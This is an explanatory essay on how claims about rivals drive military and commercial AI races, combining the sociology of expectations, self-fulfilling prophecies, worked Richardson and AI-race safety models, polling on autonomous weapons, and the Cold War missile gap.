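# How expectations about AI and about rivals drive military and commercial AI races

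## How statements about the future shape what gets built

Governments and companies often justify building an AI capability by saying that a rival will build it anyway. This argument, called the rival-imagination narrative here, predates AI by decades. It usually holds that because people can imagine a certain machine, a rival will build it, so one's own side had better build it first. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, recently made a version of this argument. In a short manifesto that Fortune (2026) covered in April, Karp and a coauthor urged American technology companies to build AI weapons, arguing that the country's enemies "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" before building theirs.

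Karp was using this prediction about what other countries will build to tell American engineers what they ought to build. According to Fortune, he and his coauthor had in mind employees who object to their companies' contracts. In 2018 Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its staff protested, and Palantir took the work on. In 2025 thirteen former Palantir employees signed an open letter criticising the company's work with the Trump administration.

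The narrative also comes in milder and more official forms. In an earlier statement to US senators, Karp called for regulation and said that if the United States and its allies do not lead in developing and governing AI, "our adversaries will". The chair and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up in 2018, argued that the United States needed "ubiquitous AI capabilities" because its rivals were adopting AI. In January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) told its commanders that military AI "is going to be a race", without naming a rival.

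Any of these people may be right about the rival. But a claim about a rival can also help make itself true, if money is spent in response and the rival notices the spending and starts building. Most of the vocabulary for telling a warning that was correct from the start from one that made itself correct comes from sociologists who studied water filters, crops and animal organs for transplant, and hardly ever weapons.

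### Looking at the future instead of into it

An expectation here means a publicly stated belief about what a technology will be able to do, which other people take into account when they act. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how such statements attract money, people and rules, and so shape the technology. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. Researchers ask who is using a forecast, what resources they are using it to raise, and whom they are using it to coordinate, and set aside whether the forecast is right.

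In Brown and Michael's account, competition matters even when no military is involved. They argue that as competition intensifies, competitors make claims about a more distant future, because the present is crowded and their rivals can't see that far ahead. Rivals therefore end up competing over things that nobody has built. More forecasting doesn't settle matters, because every new scenario exercise adds possible futures to worry about.

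They are equally firm that an expected future is not the same as what happens, since many promised technologies never arrived. They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissue and organs in human surgery, using interviews, focus groups and documents going back two decades or more to trace how expectations had changed. They observed that people tend to revise their memory of what they once expected to fit what happened, and to forget how many chance events the outcome depended on. This matters for studying arms races because a memorandum written at the time, even if it was wrong about the other side, is better evidence of what an official expected than a later memoir in which the official claims to have always known what the other side was doing.

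### From promise to requirement

A promise can become an obligation once enough people accept it. This is the central claim of Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). In this process, known as the promise–requirement cycle, people accept a promise, put it on an agenda, and turn it into a task that somebody must carry out. The thesis traces the process at several connected levels, up to Western culture's general faith in technology, and uses the worldwide race for high-definition television as an example.

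The worked example to know is about filters. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip published *The Rise of Membrane Technology* in 1998. A membrane, for an engineer, is a thin layer that lets some substances through and holds others back. Membranes take salt out of seawater, clean the blood of kidney patients and separate gases. These jobs belong to different industries with different customers, and nothing obliges anyone to regard them as a single technology. Van Lente and Rip asked how they came to be one. Their sequence runs roughly like this:

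1. Someone coins an umbrella term. Under the words "membrane technology", desalination and dialysis become parts of one thing, and that thing can have prospects.
2. Advocates make promises under the term. Because the term is wide the promises can be wide too, and a success in one corner can pass as evidence for all the others.
3. Actors position themselves. A laboratory that has studied polymers for years can now present itself as a membrane laboratory. A firm or a ministry that had no opinion about membranes now needs one, since staying out has become a decision that somebody may have to defend.
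4. An agenda forms. People break the vague promise down into particular functions that a membrane must perform, and attach projects and budgets to them. "Membranes could do this" becomes "we have to get membranes to do this".
5. The field becomes real. It has programmes, specialists and a literature, and these no longer depend on anyone's believing the original promise.

The funding in the fourth step gives the work a protected space, where it does not have to cover its costs right away. Advocates use the results to make new, narrower promises, and the cycle starts again. The gap between what they promised and what the technology does may shrink with each round, but sometimes it doesn't.

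One way to test a story of this kind is to count entries in *Chemical Abstracts*, the standard index to the chemical literature, which records the words under which chemists and indexers file work. When entries under a heading multiply, chemists may be doing more of that research, or they may be doing the same research under a more fashionable name. Such relabelling is still evidence that a label organised a field, because researchers who position their work to fit a promise would relabel it. The counts are weak evidence for the stronger claim that membrane research would have stayed small without the promise, since better membranes would also have drawn in more chemists. Every story about a rival has the same problem, because showing that the promise came first does not show that it caused what followed.

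A promise becomes a requirement faster when there is an enemy, and the membrane story had none. The leaders of NSCAI made that move in two consecutive sentences: America's military rivals are integrating AI, and the country cannot defend itself against AI-enabled threats without "ubiquitous" AI. Nobody first had to show that AI would be useful in any particular part of the armed forces. The expectation that rivals would use it was treated as enough reason to require it in every part.

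### What makes a promise work

Many promises fail. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes the successful ones as starting from a problem. The person making the promise claims to have the solution to the audience's problem, and must then persuade them that no other solution will work. Promoters of genetically modified crops offered them as the answer to world hunger, so molecular biologists described conventional plant breeding as an old technology that had reached its limits.

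A promise also needs legitimacy and credibility. Joly uses "legitimacy" to mean the reasons people freely accept limits on their later choices. Backing one technology means giving up others, with no certainty about the result, so the audience needs a good reason to commit. A general belief in progress used to provide much of that reason. Urgency provides more, and competition is one source of urgency. Joly's example is the European fear that Europe will be unable to afford its social model unless it joins the race, and that latecomers will find no place left. Joly suggests that moral duty is replacing faith in progress as that faith fades. In 2004, for example, a US commerce official listed the diseases and hunger that nanotechnology might end, and concluded that halting it would be unethical.

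The rival-imagination narrative makes pressing ahead seem both urgent and a duty. Karp told the senators that it was "our duty to press ahead" and that there was no turning back. A listener who doubts the technology can still accept the duty, because it rests on what the adversary will do.

To be credible, a promise about a technology first needs the backing of specialists in the field, or it will not survive opposition. It then has to win over government laboratories, agencies, companies, investors and the public. One way to persuade all these groups is to present the technology's advance as something like a law of nature. Joly mentions Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which people made happen and then described as if it had been inevitable. Pointing to a rival can also make a technology seem inevitable. If the other side is going to build a weapon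 regardless, decision-makers cannot choose whether it will exist and can only discuss who gets it first.

Claims about rivals are also unusually hard to check. Joly observes that broad promises escape testing, while narrower ones can fail visibly and sometimes damage the broad promise they belong to. After gene therapy disappointed, for example, researchers and regulators began to question biotechnology as a whole. The evidence about a foreign weapons programme is mostly secret, and the people who hold it often work for the institutions that want the funding. Joly has a related worry about civilian technology, where a government that advocates a promise is still supposed to protect the public interest against it, and the debate soon narrows to supporters and opponents.

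A promise that attracts investment also makes the alternatives less competitive. Technologies improve with use because users learn, costs fall with scale, complementary products appear, and each new user makes the technology more valuable to the rest. An option that nobody funds early misses these gains and is abandoned. Joly cites farming research, where investment in transgenic plants locked out ecological methods that might have done as much good or more. The promised technology can therefore become the best one available partly because people believed in it, so its success does not prove that they chose well.

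Many promises go through a period of hype and then disappointment. In the 1990s, the consulting firm Gartner charted this pattern as the hype cycle, in which excitement about a new technology peaks early, drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers more slowly as the technology proves itself. Scholars have criticised the chart's accuracy, since many technologies follow other paths. Joly instead objects that the curve makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for the promise. The chart doesn't account for episodes like one in France, where promoters of a genetically modified maize accused its opponents of keeping treatment from children with cystic fibrosis, and it later emerged that the treatment could be produced in other ways. The chart may also fit promises about rivals poorly. Buyers abandon a consumer product that disappoints, but when a country's own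 weapon disappoints, an advocate can still argue for more spending because a rival's version might work.

### Claims that make themselves true, and claims that defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief come true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is failing and all withdraw their money, causing it to fail.

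In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) argues for limiting the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a narrow class of events, though people now use it for almost any belief that has consequences. X must believe something about Y and act on that belief, and the action must cause Y to become what X believed. In Biggs's example of conflict, X attacks Y because it believes Y is aggressive, and Y fights back. In an arms race, X builds a weapon because it believes Y is building one, and Y then starts a programme that it would not otherwise have started.

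Each link can fail. X's belief may not have caused X's action. Merton's main example was white Americans who believed that Black Americans were less intelligent and denied them schooling, but Biggs suspects that this belief was more an excuse for hatred and fear than a cause of anything. Weapons buyers also have their own motives. If an air force wanted the aircraft anyway, the story about the enemy's aircraft may have helped win support for the purchase without causing it, and a different story would have had little effect on what was bought.

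Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misread what happened, a condition Merton left implicit. They see Y's weapon, conclude that they were right about Y all along, and miss their own part in it. This misreading separates a self-fulfilling prophecy from a convention. British drivers keep left because they expect others to keep left, and they know this. Leaders who understand that their programme will provoke the rival's, and go ahead anyway, are in an arms race but have not fallen for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their voters may have fallen for one, though. Biggs allows for the politician who provokes another state on purpose and profits because the public sees only unprovoked aggression.

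People sometimes act on such a belief before the evidence is in because one side has too much power over the other for the belief to be contested, or because a third party gains by spreading it. The explanation that best fits arms races is that one mistake can do much more harm than the other. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses little, while one who leaves it in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better information makes the second outcome more likely. Withdrawing can then be rational even if the rumour is probably false. A defence ministry that hears of an enemy weapon can reason the same way. Its purchases change what is prudent for the rival, even if the rival disagrees with the ministry's belief about it.

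Merton had described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in 1936. This is a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it untrue. Suppose an adviser warns that a rival will be ahead in five years, the government doubles its research budget, and five years later the rival is behind. The forecast was wrong, but the warning may still have been a good one, and it would be unfair to count it as the adviser's blunder.

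A warning about a rival can be partly self-fulfilling and partly self-defeating. "They are going to build it, and they will be ahead of us" contains two predictions. If the side that is warned responds with a crash programme, the rival may well build the thing in reply, which fulfils the first prediction, but never get ahead, which defeats the second. People who later disagree about whether such a warning came true are often judging different predictions.

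### Where beliefs about rivals come from

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival wants, and is able to do, what one's own side would in its place. The mistake is natural when information is scarce. Analysts who cannot see into a rival's ministries can ask what a sensible government would do, but they tend to imagine one like their own. The rival-imagination narrative encourages this mistake because it starts from what people at home can imagine. Analysts may then expect a programme that the rival does not want or cannot afford, or overlook one that makes sense only from the rival's point of view.

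In a security dilemma, one side takes steps for its own safety, those steps make the other side less safe, and the other side responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Two governments that want only to defend themselves can arm against each other even if neither is mistaken about the present, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for, or will be for under its next leader. Biggs's conflict case is similar but begins with a false or arbitrary belief about Y. In practice, a false estimate and a security dilemma easily reinforce each other, which makes them hard to separate in any one episode.

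Some beliefs about rivals are too general to count as estimates. A sociotechnical imaginary is a picture of a desirable or feared technological future that is widely shared and backed by institutions. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities), distinguishes the imaginary, which is the shared vision, from expectations, which are the specific claims that build and sustain it. For example, the belief that AI will decide the next war is an imaginary, while the claim that the enemy will field a particular system by 2030 is an expectation that can in principle be checked. The essay writers offer both, so their technical forecasts also lend credibility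 to the larger vision. *The Compulsory Imaginary* also borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future projected by the people closest to a technology, who claim to decide which futures are possible.

### When the expectation was simply accurate

Expectations often come true because they were accurate, so it would be a serious mistake to treat every warning as self-deception. Banks fail because they are insolvent, and enemies attack because they are aggressive. Some people who warned about rivals were right, and AI capabilities have risen very fast.

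Biggs's review of the evidence suggests that self-fulfilling prophecies are real but less common than their fame implies. Merton's own example was a bank run, set in the Chicago panic of 1932. Statistical studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in that panic, found that the banks that failed had already been in worse condition than the ones that survived. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a while, but there is little sign that they often made sound banks fail, apparently because large depositors had better information and kept their money in. Teachers' expectations do affect pupils. In experiments that misled teachers at the start of the school year into thinking certain pupils had promise, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests. Outside experiments, however, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate. Biggs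 even suggests that self-fulfilling prophecies survive because they are unusual, just as forged banknotes pass because most notes are good.

Both explanations can also be partly right about the same outcome. In an online experiment that Biggs describes, researchers reversed a chart of song downloads so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking strongly affected later downloads, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. A belief about a rival might similarly bring a weapon forward by some years or enlarge its programme, even if some version of the weapon would have been built anyway.

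Calling a claim self-fulfilling implies that events would have gone differently if nobody had made it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Psychologists can plant a false belief in one group and compare it with a group left alone, but historians of arms races have only one course of events, involving two governments. Archives sometimes offer a substitute by revealing what the rival was doing when the warning was issued, which is as close as the subject comes to a natural experiment. Dates also help, because a warning cannot have started a programme that was already under way, though it may have enlarged it. The rival's internal papers may cite the other side's plans as a reason for building. That is good evidence but not conclusive, because officials also need to justify spending to their treasury, and a foreign threat helps them do so.

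For any claim that a rival is about to build something, then, there are five questions to ask:

1. What did people claim about the rival, and on what evidence?
2. What was the rival doing at the time, as far as anyone can now establish?
3. What money and doctrine followed? (Doctrine is a military's official account of how it intends to fight, which guides training, planning and purchases.) Some of both might have come without the claim.
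4. How did the rival answer, and did it cite the other side's programme as a reason?
5. Did the claim come true, and would it have done so anyway?

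## A worked model of arming against an overestimated rival

A false belief about a rival is much more likely to come true if the rival responds to what the believer does. We can calculate how much difference this makes using an arms race model by the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953). In the model, each state arms in response to the other's forces, slows down as costs rise, and also arms to some extent for its own reasons.

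### Richardson's equations with a mistake added

In the original equations, each side reacts to the forces that the other side really has. The version here has one change, which is that each side reacts to its estimate of them. Call the sides X and Y and their forces x and y, in any unit (aircraft, say, or billions of dollars). In each period X changes its forces by

k(1 + b)y − ax + g

Here k is how strongly X reacts to its rival, a is how strongly cost restrains X's arming, and g is the domestic push to arm, which would exist even without a rival. The new term, b, is X's overestimate of Y's arms, so b = 0.5 means X thinks Y has 50% more arms than it does. Y follows the same rule with x and y swapped.

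This example uses a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10, which are round numbers that don't describe any actual arms race. If neither side misjudges the other, both settle at 50, where the reaction to the rival (15) plus the domestic push (10) equals the drag of cost (25).

| Who overestimates | X's first estimate of Y | X settles at | Y settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both, by 50% | 75 | 200 | 200 |
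| Both, by two-thirds or more | 83 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| Only X, by 50% | 75 | 83 | 70 |
| Only X, by 50%, and Y never reacts | 30 | 38 | 20 |

When both sides overestimate by 50%, they build four times the forces they would have built with accurate estimates. If they overestimate by two-thirds, each side's reaction to one unit of rival forces (0.3 × 5/3 = 0.5) equals the drag on one unit of its own, so both sides' forces grow without limit.

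The case where only X is wrong is closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Both sides start at 50, but X's advisers report that Y has 75. In the first period X adds 7.5 and Y adds nothing, because it has seen no change. In the second period Y sees X's increase and adds 2.25. After ten periods X has about 76 and Y about 64, and they eventually settle near 83 and 70. An adviser who had warned of 75 would then look nearly right, and X's government could easily miss that its own buildup had prompted Y's.

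Although Y's force has almost reached X's first estimate, X's current estimate is as wrong as the first one was. X still inflates whatever it sees by half, so it now believes that Y has about 104. A warning that Y would pull ahead would also have been false, because X finishes with the larger force.

A larger overestimate can turn out to be a more accurate prediction. With these numbers, if only X overestimates its rival, and does so by 78%, Y ends up building about 89, exactly as X feared. If X overestimates by more than that, Y builds more than X first feared.

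Suppose that Y does not react to X. Y stays at 20, the level its domestic push alone supports. X settles at 38 instead of the 32 it would have reached with an accurate estimate. It wastes six units, and its belief that Y has 30 never comes true. If Y reacts at half the usual strength, it closes only about a quarter of the gap between what it had and what X believed it had, compared with 78% at full strength. X's error is 50% in every case, so whether the belief comes true depends on how strongly Y reacts.

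Nobody can tell from a count of Y's weapons which of these happened. If Y's domestic push were about 16 instead of 10, Y would also reach 70, even with nobody mistaken. X would then settle near 62 instead of 83, but in a real case nobody knows what X "should" have built.

### How well the equations fit real arms races

Richardson compared his equations with the military budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War and found a close fit, but he had only a handful of annual figures. Some later statistical studies found that India and Pakistan each responded to the other's spending. Studies of the United States and the Soviet Union often found little response, and a country's own budget from the year before usually predicted its spending better than the rival's budget did. A good fit can also be misleading, because two budgets that both grow with their economies will rise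 together even if neither government is responding to the other.

Many scholars of defence spending therefore treat g as the most important term. On this view, budgets depend mostly on the previous year's budget, rivalry between the armed services, and the interests of manufacturers and the districts where they employ people. In the early 1970s the political scientist James Kurth described a "follow-on imperative" in American procurement, in which a large contractor tended to receive a new order as its existing production line ran down. If this view is right, claims about a rival do more to justify purchases than to cause them.

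The two explanations can also combine, because a lobby that wants a larger programme has a reason to promote a high estimate of the rival. A strong domestic push can therefore produce a large b. The model treats the two as separate constants. In the model, forces also shrink back to 50 as soon as X corrects its mistake, whereas a real programme, like membrane research, can outlast the belief that created it.

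### Why errors about AI may be large

Richardson's x and y stand for things that people can count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two sides could each enter a war expecting to win. An analyst can use a good satellite photograph to correct an estimate of a bomber fleet, but not an estimate of how well a rival's targeting software works.

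The error may also change as a technology ages. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about AI and nuclear risk, divides the life of a technology into three stages. At first, people think the technology works better than it does. After some disappointments, they enter a "trust gap", trusting it too little even though it has improved. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance, which the article calls calibration. As an example of excessive trust, the article cites American Patriot missile crews who relied on faulty identification in 2003 and shot down friendly aircraft. Its example of too little trust is from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

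According to the article, the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. An accident can also set adoption back after a promising start.

The article is about how far people trust their own side's machines, but similar errors could affect estimates of a rival. In the first stage b would be positive. During a trust gap it could turn negative, and if both sides underestimated each other by 20% they would settle at about 38 instead of 50. AI has improved so quickly that officials who remember its earlier failures might well be underestimating a rival's AI now. However, an armed force that overrates AI in general will probably overrate its own too, which could make it less alarmed about a rival's. A larger difficulty is that calibration comes from using a machine, and armies can't use their rivals' machines, so a government could learn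 exactly how well its own system works and still be badly wrong about its rival's.

### Trading safety for speed

In Richardson's equations, the cost of a race is money. Competitors building a dangerous technology can also speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

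Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

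Armstrong and his coauthors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. When μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
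| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, and an extra team usually raises it. Even two bitter enemies will stay safe if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it already wins half the time, so the added risk of disaster lowers its expected success by the same half point. Neither team gains anything by cutting safety, so both stay safe.

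A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader has to watch the team just behind it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to complete safety, so it takes more risk when its lead is small. In the model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues found that when capability matters little and enmity is low, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

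The model does not include false beliefs, but its formula for the leader's safety suggests what one could do. Suppose that e = 1 and the leader is really 0.9 ahead. It would choose a safety level of 0.9, with a 10% chance of disaster. If it wrongly believed that its lead was only 0.3, it would choose 0.3 and face a 70% chance of disaster. The false belief would add 60 percentage points of risk without bringing the rival any closer. Better intelligence would help this leader, but a leader who really was only 0.3 ahead would take the same 70% risk even with accurate intelligence.

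A newer model gives a more hopeful result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled two states that can either pause or race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control of it would be.

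The important change is to the cost of a disaster. In the 2013 model a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat by a rival, but Roussel and colleagues allow it to be far worse. If both governments think the cost is high enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races, so neither needs to trust the other. If they think it is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake.

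In the case between these, the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to pause. Both pause if each expects the other to pause, and both race if each expects the other to race, which makes their expectations correct. A public claim that the rival will never pause could therefore start the race, even if the rival had been willing to pause.

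Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a pause look narrow at present, but they cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that governments and the public are becoming more worried about losing control. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Whether a pause is rational in their model depends heavily on how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be, and polls of the public are only indirect evidence of that. In the 2013 model, ignorance was safest. Similarly, in this one, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would be worthwhile.

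### Public support when a rival has the weapon

Voters' objections, like cost, can slow a weapons programme, so it matters whether news about a rival weakens those objections. In an experiment published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm Americans' objections to autonomous weapon systems are. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. One group answered a plain question about developing them. Others first read some context, for example that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives.

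The respondents were a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country. Among those who read no added context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Horowitz (2016) wrote in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when the context made the weapons seem more necessary. In a lecture covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that moral qualms about the technology "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying it.

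Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected to Horowitz's method, arguing that leading questions will move almost anyone. Horowitz had tried only contexts that favoured the weapons, and none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. He replied that politicians frame these questions for the public all the time, so an experiment should show what their framing does. He had tested favourable contexts because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed.

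Both arguments have merit, because the experiment is poor evidence of what people believe without prompting but a good imitation of what happens when an official tells them about an enemy. Respondents could not check what they read, so a false claim would presumably have influenced them as much as a true one.

Later polls measured how rivals affect public support for military AI. In August 2018 Brookings, a US research institute, surveyed 2,000 American internet users. Thirty per cent thought AI should be developed for warfare and 39% thought it should not. With the added premise that adversaries were already developing it, support rose to 45% and opposition fell to 25%.

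Gallup found a shift of nearly the same size seven years later. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, but if other nations developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that the share who "strongly" supported the weapons rose by 13 points to 25% in that case, and that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. The Axios headline names China, but Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about other nations in general.

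Neither poll was a randomised experiment. Brookings asked everyone both questions in a row, and Gallup seems to have done the same, which could have led people to answer the second question by adjusting their first answer. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, is the closest thing to a replication of Horowitz's work. Information that rivals were developing lethal autonomous weapons again raised support. Information that allies were developing them also raised support, which is hard to explain by fear alone. Some respondents may have concluded that the weapons were becoming normal, or were coming anyway. Competition from other countries did not reduce support for international limits on such weapons, so people who accepted the argument for building them had not given up on controlling them.

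The kind of enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that found no significant difference in support between using autonomous weapons against a terrorist group and against an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed people's answers in similar ways across the four countries.

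Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. People with more hawkish foreign policy views were more likely to support military AI, as were those who saw AI as beneficial. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI also tended to support its military use. Jungherr and his coauthors suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity, though a correlation cannot establish that.

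People also distinguish between studying a weapon and using it. In a poll by ITIF (2026), a US technology-policy think tank, only 21% of respondents wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But 71% agreed that it should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it, even if it chose not to deploy them. A rival would find it hard to tell such a programme from preparation for an attack, which is how a security dilemma begins.

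## The missile gap and the Soviet nuclear-powered bomber

In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to pull far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. They called this expected lead the missile gap. Some also believed that the Soviets were already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. Both beliefs were false. The Soviet Union had a very large missile force about ten years later, but no country has ever put a nuclear-powered bomber into service. The United States has since declassified many of its intelligence estimates from those years, so researchers can compare what analysts expected with what the Soviets had.

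### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier scare about ordinary bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet long-range bomber. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, American intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

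The journalist Fred Kaplan explains where this number came from in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. Analysts measured the Moscow bomber factory from captured German photographs, assumed it ran two shifts, applied an American rule of thumb for how quickly aircraft production speeds up, and added a second factory they expected the Soviets to build. They also assumed the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets. American targeting studies suggested this would take about 500 bombers, so an estimate near 500 looked right.

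CIA economists found the mistake from the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small.

The two sides were still arguing when the Soviets announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Analysts could now drop their bomber forecast and keep their view of what the Soviets wanted. In November they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan found no solid evidence for this forecast and concluded that Air Force intelligence had essentially reused its old bomber number for missiles. At the time, the United States planned to have 65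 Atlas missiles ready by 1961.

### The estimates and the launchers

In their 1958 estimate, the agencies still expected the Soviets to have 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962. They began to disagree after that estimate. The forecasts below come from Bird and Bird and from a once-secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in the same collection. Some are for missiles and others are for launchers. The last column shows how many launchers the Soviets had, as analysts later established.

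| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of majority range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of majority range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
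| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high, and the Air Force still expected much faster growth than the other agencies did.

Better evidence had changed American estimates of the Soviet missile force. The U-2 spy plane had photographed the Soviet test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be, and its flights over the Soviet Union ended when the Soviets shot down one of the planes in May 1960. That August an American CORONA satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing and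 had hardly any ICBMs. By late summer the satellites had photographed enough of the country to show that many suspected missile sites were something else or were barely under construction.

### Why the estimates were so high

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. By June, CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. The existing Soviet missile, the SS-6, was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it needed bulky support equipment and a supercooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. The Soviets decided to deploy very few and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7. The Americans did not know this and could see that SS-6 tests were continuing, so they expected the Soviets to deploy it in large numbers.

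Analysts had also been estimating what the Soviets could build. The 1958 *National Intelligence Estimate* assessed how soon they could field "arbitrarily-selected quantities" of ICBMs. Politicians read such figures as forecasts of what the Soviets would build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. His suspicion was understandable, since the administration had changed its method and got a more comfortable answer in an election year. Still, the new method was better for predicting the size of the Soviet force.

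The Air Force benefited from high estimates of the Soviet missile force, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one, both to hit the Soviet missiles and to replace the bombers they might destroy. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from low estimates. Their forecasts were the most accurate, but in August 1960 they predicted 200 missiles for mid-1963, more than twice the real number. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took these forecasts seriously, partly because the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

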